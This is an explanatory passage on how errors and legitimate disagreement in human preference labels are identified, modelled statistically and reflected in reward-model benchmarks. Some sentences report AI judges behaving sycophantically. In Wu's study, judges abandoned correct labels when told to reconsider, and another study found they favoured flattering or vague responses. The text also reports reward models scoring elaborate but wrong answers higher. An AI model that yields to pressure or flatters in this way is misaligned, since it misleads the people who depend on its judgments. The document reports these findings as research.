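2. At least a month later, the same four people see all the reasons for each item without names, including their own. They mark whether each reason makes sense for its label.
3. A label is an error if none of the people who gave it approves their own reason. If even one of them does, the label stays.

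In one example, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second statement is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise doesn't give a maximum price. A third chose contradiction because the premise mentions cents rather than $5, and the fourth chose entailment. In the second round, the third and fourth annotators rejected their own reasons, so both labels count as errors. Two of the other annotators still accepted the reason for contradiction, so a vote among them would have kept that label even though the annotator who chose it no longer accepted the reason for it.

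In the first round, annotators produced 878 different item-label pairs for the 500 items. After the second round 749 remained, so 129 (15%) were errors. This rate is probably higher than usual, because the items came from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The items still averaged 1.5 labels each after the second round, so much of the disagreement remained.

Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. When the researchers instead kept only reasons that at least two of the other three annotators approved, 642 labels remained and agreement reached 0.69. Some of this increase is automatic, because deleting labels that people reject also deletes disagreement. Higher agreement isn't necessarily better either, since the other annotators can reject a valid minority reading. Of the 153 reasons for "neutral" that either the annotator who wrote them or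 the other annotators rejected, the writer still supported 92, and the procedure can't settle who was right about those.

The method also misses a mistake when the annotator who made it sincerely defends it. Some annotators may withdraw a good reason because the others' reasons sound more convincing, though leaving out names should reduce the social pressure.

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from personal habit. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that three of the four annotators chose "neutral" in over half of their labels, and one did so in nearly 60%. People seem to differ in how much a premise must establish before they call a statement true or false. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) treats such habits as information about the annotator rather than mistakes.

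### Can anyone else find the errors?

After the annotators had identified their own errors, Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether other people or software could find those errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. The table shows the number of real errors among the 100 most suspicious labels, and the average precision, which summarises the whole ranking and is 100 for a perfect one.

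| Method | Errors in the top 100 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 15 | 14.7 |
| Metadata Archaeology: compares how a small model learned each label with how it learned known errors | 18 | 17.7 |
| Datamaps: flags labels that a small model found hard to learn | 24 | 22.8 |
| GPT-3.5, judging the reasons | 21 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4, judging the reasons | 46 | 31.3 |
| Fewest votes from 100 crowdworkers | 35 | 32.5 |
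| Fewest votes from the four annotators | 42 | 40.8 |
| Least approval of the reasons by the other annotators | 47 | 46.5 |

GPT-4 almost matched the annotators at the top of the list but did worse over the whole ranking. It had an advantage over Metadata Archaeology and Datamaps, which didn't use the written reasons. Weber-Genzel and colleagues got the best result, an average precision of 50.4, when they ranked labels by the four annotators' votes and used Datamaps to break ties.

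Of the 100 labels with the least support from crowdworkers' votes, 35 were errors, more than twice as many as chance would give. For each of the other 65, someone who had given the label still defended it more than a month later. GPT-4 also mistook valid minority labels for errors, and at least 43 of its 54 false alarms were on items with several valid labels. An unpopular label is worth checking, but in this dataset it was more likely to be defensible than wrong.

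### Would the same procedure work for preferences?

Weber-Genzel and colleagues applied their procedure only to inference, and nobody seems to have published a version for preference pairs. Preferences would be harder to check. An annotator who doubts an inference can go back to the premise, but a reason for a preference, such as "the short answer is easier to read", will nearly always make sense and may not be the rater's real reason.

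In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well people recognise their own choices. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of responses. For four of each participant's pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one," and asked them to justify the choice. Participants objected in only 9% of the 200 cases. One participant had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be called the morning star. When the page showed the rejected answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

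The experiment may overstate the problem. The rejected response appeared on its own, so participants had to remember the other one. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly mentioned it, but 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Many pairs may also have been close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time. Even so, people can evidently write a plausible reason for a choice they didn't make. A second round for preference labels should therefore show both responses again and hide the rater's original choice. Otherwise, raters may approve a reason because it sounds sensible.

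Asking an AI judge to reconsider is even less informative. When Wu told thirteen models that the other response was much better and that they should think again, the median model switched 91% of the time. If a judge would withdraw almost any label under mild pressure, its withdrawal doesn't show that the label was wrong. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and newer judges may switch less often.

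### When confident writing hides mistakes

Raters won't withdraw a label because of an error in the text that they never noticed. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied how often raters miss errors, using models that are now several generations old. One group of crowdworkers gave 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides an overall score from 1 to 5. Another group marked specific errors in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

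Inattention is an unlikely explanation. The researchers had planted responses that belonged to a different prompt, and workers scored these below the accompanying response over 97% of the time. The planted responses also revealed a halo effect. Workers reported more factual errors in them, although attaching a text to the wrong prompt doesn't make it less true. The workers seem to have decided that these responses were bad and then assumed they were inaccurate too.

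Hosking and colleagues had models write in either a cautious or an assertive style, and checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, missing more in the assertive responses and fewer in the cautious ones. By the researchers' count, the cautious responses contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own labels aren't an ideal standard. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, though this may be partly because good answers sound more confident.

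Later studies of citations suggest that raters penalise mistakes they can see. In *Search Arena* (2025), users compared chatbots that search the web. Irrelevant citations improved a response's chances of being preferred almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 in a statistical model), but users had to open and read a source to discover that it was irrelevant. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges penalised responses whose citations didn't match the reference list, which anyone can check without leaving the page. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a site for comparing answers about scientific literature, preferred correctly attributed citations, perhaps because they knew the subject well enough to notice bad ones.

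A user who rates a response higher for an irrelevant citation would probably change their mind after reading the source. That makes the label a rater error, even if most users would give the same one. The rare user who does read the source would be correct but in the minority, so a developer who removed dissenting labels would remove that user's label.

AI judges have biases of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that they preferred sycophantic responses about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. They also favoured vague responses more than people did.

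### When several responses are valid

A rater comparing two responses has to pick a winner unless ties are allowed. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that this forced choice makes people appear to disagree when they would accept the same responses. For example, one person may say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another may say 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Both answers are defensible, and many Malaysians might accept either.

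To test this, the researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge three responses to each of 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three participants marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a reason. On 85 prompts (79%), two or more responses were each accepted by at least two participants. One prompt concerned the use of Malay in a private company. All three participants accepted a practical answer about corporate life, and two also accepted an answer about language and national identity. A developer who kept only the most popular response would lose the second answer.

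The 79% is weaker evidence than it appears. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, each response would have had a 72% chance of approval from at least two of the three participants, and two or more responses would have passed on about 80% of prompts. The 79% therefore reflects participants' willingness to accept most responses and isn't evidence that they agreed about which ones were valid. When all three had to approve, 23 prompts had more than one acceptable response, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

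The design also made multiple acceptable responses likely. The researchers chose prompts on which backgrounds might matter, tried to generate responses with different positions, and told participants that there was no single correct answer. The participants' explanations are better evidence than the counts, because they give coherent practical and cultural reasons for accepting the less popular responses. But the paper presents only a few examples, and 20 people can't represent a country.

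A rater can find two responses acceptable and still prefer one, so the study doesn't show that ordinary preference labels are wrong. It does show how a form that forces a choice can create a minority. On 44 of the 107 prompts, two or more responses tied for the most approvals. If participants had been forced to choose between the tied responses, some would have been in the minority even though the group had approved both answers equally often.

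## How do statistical models of label noise assign blame?

Asking raters to reconsider their own labels is slow, and it only works if the same people come back. Statistical models of label noise take less work. They assume that every pair has one correct label, that this label is sometimes reversed, and that the rate of reversal can be estimated from the labels themselves. Such a model can blame only the causes it has a parameter for. The simplest has one parameter for the whole dataset, and richer ones add parameters for each rater or each pair. None of the standard models has a parameter for a prompt that two people read differently, so they have to attribute that disagreement to something else.

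### One flip rate for every label

Suppose every label has the same chance ε of being the reverse of the correct one. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use this assumption to correct the penalty that each label adds during DPO training. The same correction works for a reward model:

corrected penalty = [(1 − ε) × penalty for the recorded label − ε × penalty for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

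The correction is unbiased, meaning that on average it gives the same penalty as the correct label would. Let a be the ordinary penalty for the correct label and b the ordinary penalty for the opposite one. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is correct, and the corrected penalty is [(1 − ε)a − εb] / (1 − 2ε). With probability ε the label is reversed, and a and b swap places. In the average, the terms containing b cancel and those containing a add up to a × [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which equals a.

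In the coffee example, with a margin of 1.39, the penalty was 0.22 for a label favoring the short answer and 1.61 for one favoring the long answer. With a flip rate of 20%, the corrected penalties are −0.24 and 2.07. If the short answer is the correct choice, the average corrected penalty is 0.8 × (−0.24) + 0.2 × 2.07, which equals the original penalty of 0.22.

The correction doesn't identify which labels are wrong. At a flip rate of 20%, it adds one third to how strongly every label pushes on the margin, so reversed labels also push harder in the wrong direction. The method works only because correct labels outnumber reversed ones. The developer also needs the right explanation for the disagreement, because the formula makes the same adjustment whether raters were careless or the prompt had two readings.

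The correction breaks down as the flip rate ε approaches one half, because 1 − 2ε approaches zero. At 40%, the two corrected penalties in the coffee example are −2.6 and 4.4. At 49%, they are about −34 and 36, and they still have to average out to 0.22. According to Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, matching the accuracy of clean data takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is about 3 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times at 40% and 2,500 times at 49%. At 50%, more data doesn't help because the labels are random.

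### Random flips and real labels

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested the correction on artificial noise. They used GPT-2 Large, a small and now very old language model, to complete the openings of film reviews, and used a sentiment classifier's scores to determine which completion was truly more positive. They discarded pairs with nearly equal scores, kept 10,000 for training and reversed each label with 40% probability. The policy model trained with ordinary DPO had an average reward of 0.88 on these noisy labels, compared with 0.99 on clean ones. The corrected version reached 0.99 on the noisy labels. A common alternative, which mixes a little of the opposite label's penalty into each label's own penalty, reached only 0.83.

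With a separate reward model trained first, the corrected version reached 0.94 and the uncorrected one 0.78. These are large gains, but the noise was exactly the kind the formula assumes, with flips that were independent of the text and no comparisons that were close.

The researchers also trained on unaltered labels from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses. The flip rate in that dataset is unknown, so they tried values from 10% to 40% and got the best results with 10%. They then had AI judges compare the trained models' responses with those the human raters had preferred. Ordinary DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 22.2% for GPT-2 Large and 45.8% for Llama 2 7B. With the correction, the improvements were 24.3% and 51.2%. The correction may help with real labels, but the gains are smaller than the artificial test might suggest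 and are reported without margins of error. A better score with ε set to 10% doesn't show that 10% of the labels are wrong, because the correction makes training more aggressive whatever the cause of the noise.

### A separate accuracy for each rater

To blame a particular rater, a model needs a separate error estimate for each one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a method for estimating each observer's error rates from patient records, where several observers may record different answers and the true answer is unknown.

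In the version most relevant to preference pairs, each rater has a single accuracy that applies to every pair. Suppose a rater with 90% accuracy prefers response A, and two raters with 60% accuracy prefer B. If A is correct, the chance of these three labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and if B is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If A and B were equally likely to be correct to begin with, the chance that A is correct is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, even though most of the raters preferred B.

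The accuracies come from an alternating procedure:

1. Guess the correct labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by comparing their labels with the guesses.
3. Recalculate the chance that each label is correct, giving more weight to the more accurate raters.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

This looks circular, but the raters' agreement with one another contains real information. If their mistakes are independent, the 90% rater will agree with each of the others on 58% of pairs, while the two 60% raters will agree with each other on only 52%. For two raters with accuracies a and b,

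2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The three agreement rates are consistent with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, but also with 10%, 40% and 40%, because reversing everyone's labels leaves their agreement unchanged. The method therefore has to assume that raters are usually right. It also needs many shared pairs, and having more raters helps. With 2,500 shared pairs, the 52% agreement rate would still be uncertain by about two points in either direction, so those two raters could be no better than chance.

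### When careful raters look careless

*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) assumes that each labeller acts independently and has a single fixed accuracy that doesn't depend on the true label. Prompts with two readings violate the independence assumption, because labellers who take the rarer reading will all disagree with the majority on the same pairs.

Suppose half the prompts in a dataset are like the PostgreSQL request, and most raters want a simulation. One careful rater always takes such requests as asking for a description. By their own reading, they choose the better response 95% of the time. If whatever suits one reading fails the other, their labels match the common reading on 95% of the clear prompts but only 5% of the ambiguous ones. Once the method has settled on the common reading as the truth, it estimates their accuracy as

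0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 50%

An estimated accuracy of 50% is no better than chance, so the careful rater's votes get no weight, even on the clear prompts where they were nearly always right. A hurried rater who shares the common reading and gets 70% of all pairs right has an estimated accuracy of 70%. If only a fifth of the prompts were ambiguous, the careful rater's estimated accuracy would be 77%, still well below 95%.

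Shared misunderstandings cause the opposite problem. When three independent raters with 60% accuracy agree, they are right 77% of the time. If they agree because they all trusted the same false sentence, their labels give about as much information as one label, but a calculation that assumes independence still gives 77%.

*OpinionRank* (2021), which proposes another way of weighting unreliable labellers, acknowledges that two labellers can give different labels that are each correct from a different perspective. A model with a single correct label per pair can't represent this, so it has to treat persistent dissent as evidence of inaccuracy. However, the annotators in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study still defended most of their least popular labels.

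### Hard pairs and reversed raters

Another possibility is to blame the pair. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced a model called GLAD, in which the chance of a correct label depends on the rater's ability α multiplied by the item's easiness β:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

On an item with an easiness of 1, a rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time and one with an ability of 0.5 is right 62% of the time. On a harder item, with an easiness of 0.1, they are right 55% and 51% of the time. A wrong answer on the harder item is therefore weak evidence about either rater's ability, and it barely lowers the estimate for a good rater.

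In one simulation, 50 labellers sorted 1,000 images, half of them hard. All the labellers were perfect on easy images, but on hard ones good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the images wrong, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, but with that ratio a majority vote would hardly ever be wrong. An error rate of 11.2% fits about two good labellers and 48 bad ones, so the ratio is probably reversed. If so, the simulation shows that GLAD can identify a few good labellers among many bad ones.

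Whitehill and colleagues also tested GLAD on real human labels. Twenty online workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine, and two certified experts in facial expressions supplied the correct answers. GLAD matched the experts on 78% of the photographs and majority vote on 72%, a difference of ten photographs. This is better evidence than a simulation, but the correct answer in this task depends on a physical fact, whether a particular muscle around the eye is active, and there is often no such fact to settle which of two chatbot responses is better.

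Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, brought rater quality into the Bradley-Terry model. In their version, Crowd-BT, each rater has a probability η of agreeing with the true preference. If p is the ordinary Bradley-Terry chance of preferring A, then

P(this rater prefers A) = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

With p at 80%, a rater whose η is 0.9 prefers A 74% of the time. If the two responses are equally good, p is 50% and the rater has a 50% chance of choosing A at any η, so the label gives Crowd-BT no evidence about the rater's quality. At an η of 0.5, a rater's labels have no effect on the scores. In the paper's experiments with real data, modelling rater quality improved the rankings. A strategy for choosing which rater should judge which pair next reached 90% of the best accuracy for 3% of the full labelling cost.

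Both models allow for raters who are wrong more often than right, and reverse their labels. GLAD gives these raters a negative ability, and Crowd-BT gives them an η near zero. Chen and colleagues call them malicious or poorly informed. When Whitehill and colleagues added artificial labellers who usually gave the opposite of the true answer, majority vote quickly became less accurate, while GLAD stayed accurate.

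Reversing votes makes sense when a rater has misunderstood the instructions, but Crowd-BT can also reverse the votes of a rater who understood the task and answered honestly. If a rater likes short answers, in a dataset where most people prefer long ones and the pairs differ mainly in length, Crowd-BT would estimate a low η and count each of that rater's votes for a short answer as a vote for the long one. The reward model would then learn the opposite of what the rater said.

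GLAD penalizes such people less for disagreeing with the majority, because it assigns a low easiness to pairs that divide raters. But it still treats each of these pairs as having one correct answer that is hard to see, when the pair may have two answers that are easy to see.

### A different error rate for each pair

Many preference datasets don't record who gave each label. Two recent methods work without this information by letting the error rate vary with the text rather than the rater.

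*CleanRM*, published in October 2026, is the method mentioned earlier that relies on a few clean labels. It rates responses one at a time rather than in pairs. To test it, the researchers labeled the responses in three datasets good or bad based on their ratings. They treated these labels as the truth and set aside 5% as clean. They then reversed some of the rest, using another reward model's predictions to make some labels more likely to be reversed than others.

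The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model could predict. A negative R² means the model did worse than always guessing the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One flip rate for all labels | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best rival method with clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
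| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Letting the modelled error rate vary helps when the actual rate varies. The researchers had made the noise uneven, so the result of comparing CleanRM with the single flip rate isn't surprising. The clean labels also came from the same source as the test labels, so the experiment measures how well CleanRM recovers the original ratings, including any mistakes in them.

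This approach can easily turn a difference in values into an error, as one of the paper's own examples shows. Two responses are both appropriate, but one offers practical help and the other offers empathy and reassurance. The researchers grant that neither criterion is "universally dominant", but they stipulate that the true preference favours the practical response and count labels for the empathetic one as noise. In a real project, the people who supply the clean labels make that choice. If they all read a prompt the common way, the method will estimate that raters are unreliable on similar prompts.

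The other method needs no clean labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) matches recorded labels to the reward model's predictions, possibly for different responses. A match has a small penalty if the two responses have similar meanings and the label agrees with the prediction. Optimal transport finds the set of matches with the smallest total penalty. The method matches only a set share of the labels, so it leaves out those with the largest penalties and trains on the rest. In effect, it discards labels that conflict with the labels on similar responses.

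The researchers tested this on the same three datasets, reversing 20% of the training labels. R² rose from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. They then used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train chatbots. On HarmBench, a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, the average safety score of the chatbot based on Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 0.727 to 0.745.

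Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on correct labels being more consistent with their neighbours than wrong ones, and that systematic errors could make it fail. A correct label can also look inconsistent. "Coffee contains little caffeine" and "decaffeinated coffee contains little caffeine" are similar sentences, but only the second is true. If most raters miss the difference, the correct label from a rater who noticed it will look inconsistent with its neighbours.

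### Are 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF wrong?

Pan and colleagues also estimated how noisy five public datasets are before anyone adds artificial errors. Their estimates were 39% for HH-RLHF (125,334 of 321,600 samples) and 48% for SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes. The other three ranged from 1.4% to 6.1%.

They used Cleanlab, a program based on a method from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) for finding mislabelled examples. The method's basic rule has three steps.

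1. Train a classifier on the labels, and have it predict the label of each example without having trained on that example.
2. For each class, take all the examples that carry its label and average the probability that the classifier gives to that class.
3. Flag an example if the classifier's probability for a different class is at least as high as that class's average.

The rule measures whether a label conflicts with a classifier's predictions. To treat such a conflict as an error, Northcutt and colleagues assume that every example has one true label and that the chance of a mistake depends only on that label. These assumptions are reasonable for many photographs, since people confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs. But even with photographs, the method can count a true label as an error. It estimated that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles were wrongly labeled "projectile",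 although a missile is a projectile.

The rule can flag many preference labels even when none are wrong. The 321,600 samples are exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF's public training set, so Pan and colleagues seem to have treated each response as a separate example, good if it had won its comparison and bad if it had lost. But whether a response wins depends on the response it was compared with. Suppose a classifier that sees one response at a time gives half of them a 60% chance of having won and the other half 40%, and that these chances are accurate. The average probability for the winners is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the rule flags every losing response with a 60% chance, which is 40% of the losers. By the same arithmetic it flags 40% of the winners, so it would estimate 40% noise in a dataset with no errors.

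A classifier that had learned nothing would flag about half the labels, which is close to the figure for SHP. Pan and colleagues don't name the classifier they used, so it is hard to say how much of the 39% comes from its weakness.

The rule can also flag contested and underspecified pairs. Suppose a classifier that sees both responses correctly predicts that 68% of raters will prefer the simulated PostgreSQL server. If its average confidence in such labels across the dataset is 65%, the rule flags every label for the description and none for the simulation. If the average is 75%, the rule flags no labels for either. So whether a minority label counts as noise depends partly on how predictable the other labels are. Low estimates can also mislead, because a consistent bias would be easy to predict and so wouldn't count as noise. GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, for which the estimate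 was 6%, and that figure would leave out any consistent bias in its judgments.

A rough check suggests that 39% is too high for random errors. Pitis and colleagues cited a figure of about 65% for how often annotators agree when choosing between two responses. If each label had an independent 39% chance of being reversed, two annotators would agree at most 0.61² + 0.39², or 52%, of the time. For them to agree 65% of the time, the flip rate could be at most about 23%, and it would be lower if close calls and differences in taste cause some of the disagreement. Errors that raters share could be more common, because they don't reduce agreement. The 65% figure also isn't specific to HH-RLHF, but the gap is large.

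Pan and colleagues use the estimate to decide how many labels their method leaves out, which would be 39% on HH-RLHF. The experiments don't show whether this would help, because Pan and colleagues ran them only on the three datasets with low estimates, which they treated as reliable before flipping some of the labels themselves.

### Can richer models absorb the disagreement?

A defender of these models could argue that they fail because they leave out terms, which can be added. The careful rater who seemed to be guessing at random was 95% accurate on clear prompts and 5% accurate on ambiguous ones. A model that estimates the two accuracies separately can keep that rater's votes on the clear prompts. GLAD's easiness term already helps it avoid underrating good raters on pairs that divide people, and a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores can represent some of the remaining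 variation.

This is a good reply if the aim is to stop one kind of disagreement from spoiling the rest of the data, but it requires much more data than developers usually collect, as the table shows.

| Model | What it can blame | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One flip rate | The dataset as a whole | A good estimate of the flip rate |
| Dawid and Skene | A rater | Rater identities, several raters per pair and many pairs per rater |
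| GLAD | A rater or a hard item | The same, with enough labels per item to estimate its difficulty |
| Crowd-BT | A rater or a close call | Rater identities and responses that appear in several comparisons |
| CleanRM | A kind of response | Trusted labels on similar responses |
| Optimal transport | A label that conflicts with its neighbours | A measure of similarity and an estimate of the share of wrong labels |
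| Separate accuracies for each kind of prompt | A rater on one kind of prompt | Rater identities and many labels from each rater on each kind |

Estimating a rater's accuracy to within ten percentage points takes around 64 labels if that accuracy is about 80%, even when the correct answers are known. Estimating it separately for five kinds of prompt takes around 320 labels from each rater. The developer also has to sort the prompts correctly beforehand, because the separate accuracies don't help if the ambiguous requests are spread across all five kinds. HH-RLHF's public files contain only the preferred and rejected texts, so nobody can fit a model with rater terms to them.

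The improved model fits the disagreement without explaining it. It still gives the careful rater an accuracy of 5% on ambiguous prompts and, like GLAD and Crowd-BT, would reverse their labels there. To represent the rater as correct under another reading of the prompt, the model would have to allow two correct labels for the pair, and ratings alone often can't determine whether it should.

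## When is the reward model wrong, and when are the labels it is tested on?

Developers test a reward model on preference pairs held out of its training. The model scores both responses in each pair, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response labeled as better gets the higher score. When the scores don't match the label, either the model or the label may be wrong, but accuracy counts every mismatch as a model error.

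### Different faults, same score

Let a be the reward model's true accuracy and e the share of reference labels that are wrong. The model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A model that is right 95% of the time, tested on labels with 20% errors, scores 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%. A model that is right 80% of the time, tested on labels with 5% errors, scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, which is also 77%. The developer should fix the labels in the first case and the model in the second, but can't tell the two cases apart from the score alone. Even a perfect model would score only 80% on the first set of labels.

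A developer who knows e can calculate a with the same correction as for careless raters, but usually nobody knows e. If e could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, a score of 77% is consistent with any true accuracy from 80% to 95%.

Independent label errors don't change the ranking of models. They multiply every accuracy gap by 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate, so with 20% errors a ten-point lead becomes a six-point lead. Errors that a reward model shares with the raters can reverse the ranking. Suppose raters wrongly prefer the longer answer on 20% of pairs, and a reward model trained on similar raters' labels makes the same errors on the same pairs. It is right 80% of the time but agrees with every label, so it scores 100% and beats a model that is right 95% of the time.

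The formula also assumes that every pair has a correct label, but pairs that divide people by taste have none. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models tend to be just as confident about these pairs as about pairs that have one.

### Labels that someone can check

One remedy is to test reward models on pairs with very few wrong labels. *RewardBench* (2024) set the usual format, a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, covering chat, reasoning and safety. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results when developers used the models for training.

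*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished messages from real chatbot users. In most of the benchmark, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. For each domain, the table shows how the researchers checked the labels and how the top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored.

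| Domain | How the researchers checked the labels | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Two language models had to agree, with spot checks | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program tested each response | 66.3% |
| Maths | Majority vote among answers, then a manual check | 77.6% |
| Safety | Written rubrics and a manual check | 96.7% |
| Focus (staying on topic) | Manual check of the method, not of every example | 98.4% |
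| Ties (several correct answers) | Manual check | 81.2% |

A program that checks for the letter u hardly ever makes a mistake, so the low score for precise instructions comes almost entirely from the reward model's errors. Part of the gap comes from the format, because the correct response has to beat three others. A model that got each comparison right 87% of the time, independently, would get all three right only 66% of the time. The factuality score is harder to interpret, since two language models can make the same factual error. In maths, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 89.8% of the labels when used as a judge, so wrong labels probably explain less than half of the 22 points that the top model lost.

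The ties domain covers questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". An ordinary preference pair would force a choice between "red" and "green", so the label would be arbitrary. Malik and colleagues instead check that every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and that the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If red scores 4, green 1 and brown 0, the model passes the first check and fails the second.

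A good benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good training signal. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to various test questions, and the quality of the choices correlated with the benchmark score at 0.87. When they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, the benchmark score was much less closely related to the quality of the resulting policy models. Reward models scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good policy models. Some with top scores produced poor ones, particularly if they had been built on a different base model from the policy model. A reward model that judges the benchmark's responses correctly can still misjudge those the policy model writes during training.

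### When the wrong answer looks better

Length and formatting are the faults that researchers have isolated most cleanly. RM-Bench, another benchmark, starts with a correct and an incorrect response to the same prompt. Each exists in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three groups:

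- Easy: the correct response has the more elaborate style.
- Normal: the styles match.
- Hard: the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on a public preference dataset. The model scored 87.6% on the Easy comparisons, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

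Wrong labels can't explain the drop. The same answers appear in all three groups with the same labels, so the label error rate e is the same in each unless the rewriting changed which answer was correct. By the formula, label errors would make the drop look smaller than it is. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the 45-point difference between Easy and Hard would correspond to a true difference of 50 points. The accuracies also allow a rough estimate of how much style matters. In log-odds, the scale on which the Bradley-Terry model measures margins, a more elaborate style adds about 1.1 to the margin and being correct adds about 0.9.

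Reward models learn to score longer responses higher from their training data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite a finding by Singhal and colleagues that the longer response wins 56–63% of comparisons in open preference datasets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score. Many of those labels may be good, because a longer answer often contains more information. The reward model's mistake is to score longer answers higher even when they are wrong.

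To change this without collecting new labels, the researchers estimated how each training pair affected the three groups, adjusted the pairs' weights and retrained the model. Accuracy rose to 56.6% on the Hard comparisons, but it fell to 73.6% on the Easy ones and fell slightly, to 69.1%, on the Normal ones, where style is held equal. The reweighting made the model rely less on style but did not make it better at recognising a correct answer.

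As a side effect, the reweighted model got worse on prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. The researchers traced most of this to training pairs in which a long response had beaten a short refusal. Judged by length alone, these pairs look like examples of the bias, but the raters may well have chosen the long response because it helped.

Reward models have other persistent faults besides length bias. Fein and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Wang, Donoway and Murfet, found biases across five reward models involving length, expressions of uncertainty, position, sycophancy and the style of particular models.

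### Does the score depend on the prompt at all?

A reward model should score how well a response answers its prompt. One test is to delete the prompt and see whether the score changes. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing the question from worked solutions to reasoning problems generally changed the score less than removing other parts of the input. The paper concludes that reward models mainly score whether a solution is coherent and complete. If so, a flawless solution to the wrong problem could get a high score. But a solution often reveals its question. A person can guess the problem from "3x = 12, so x = 4", and perhaps the reward model can too.

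*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) avoids this difficulty by keeping the responses fixed and changing the prompt. Each of its 1,097 test items has four responses to the same basic request, written in different styles, and four prompts, each suited to a different response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt requests a precise legal definition and another an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. A reward model that ignored the prompt would always rank the four responses in the same order. It would pick the right response for one prompt in four and get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right.

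The best of the 24 model configurations that Zhou and Li tested reached 49.3% when choosing among four responses and 70.0% when choosing between two. That is clearly better than ignoring the prompt, but far from reliable. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 49.2% on the four-response task and 78.4% on RewardBench 2, although guessing scores 25% on both the four-response task and most of RewardBench 2. Reward models given extra context did fairly well on a similar task, but the context in that task decided between two responses with different content, while in Zhou and Li's test it decides mostly between styles.

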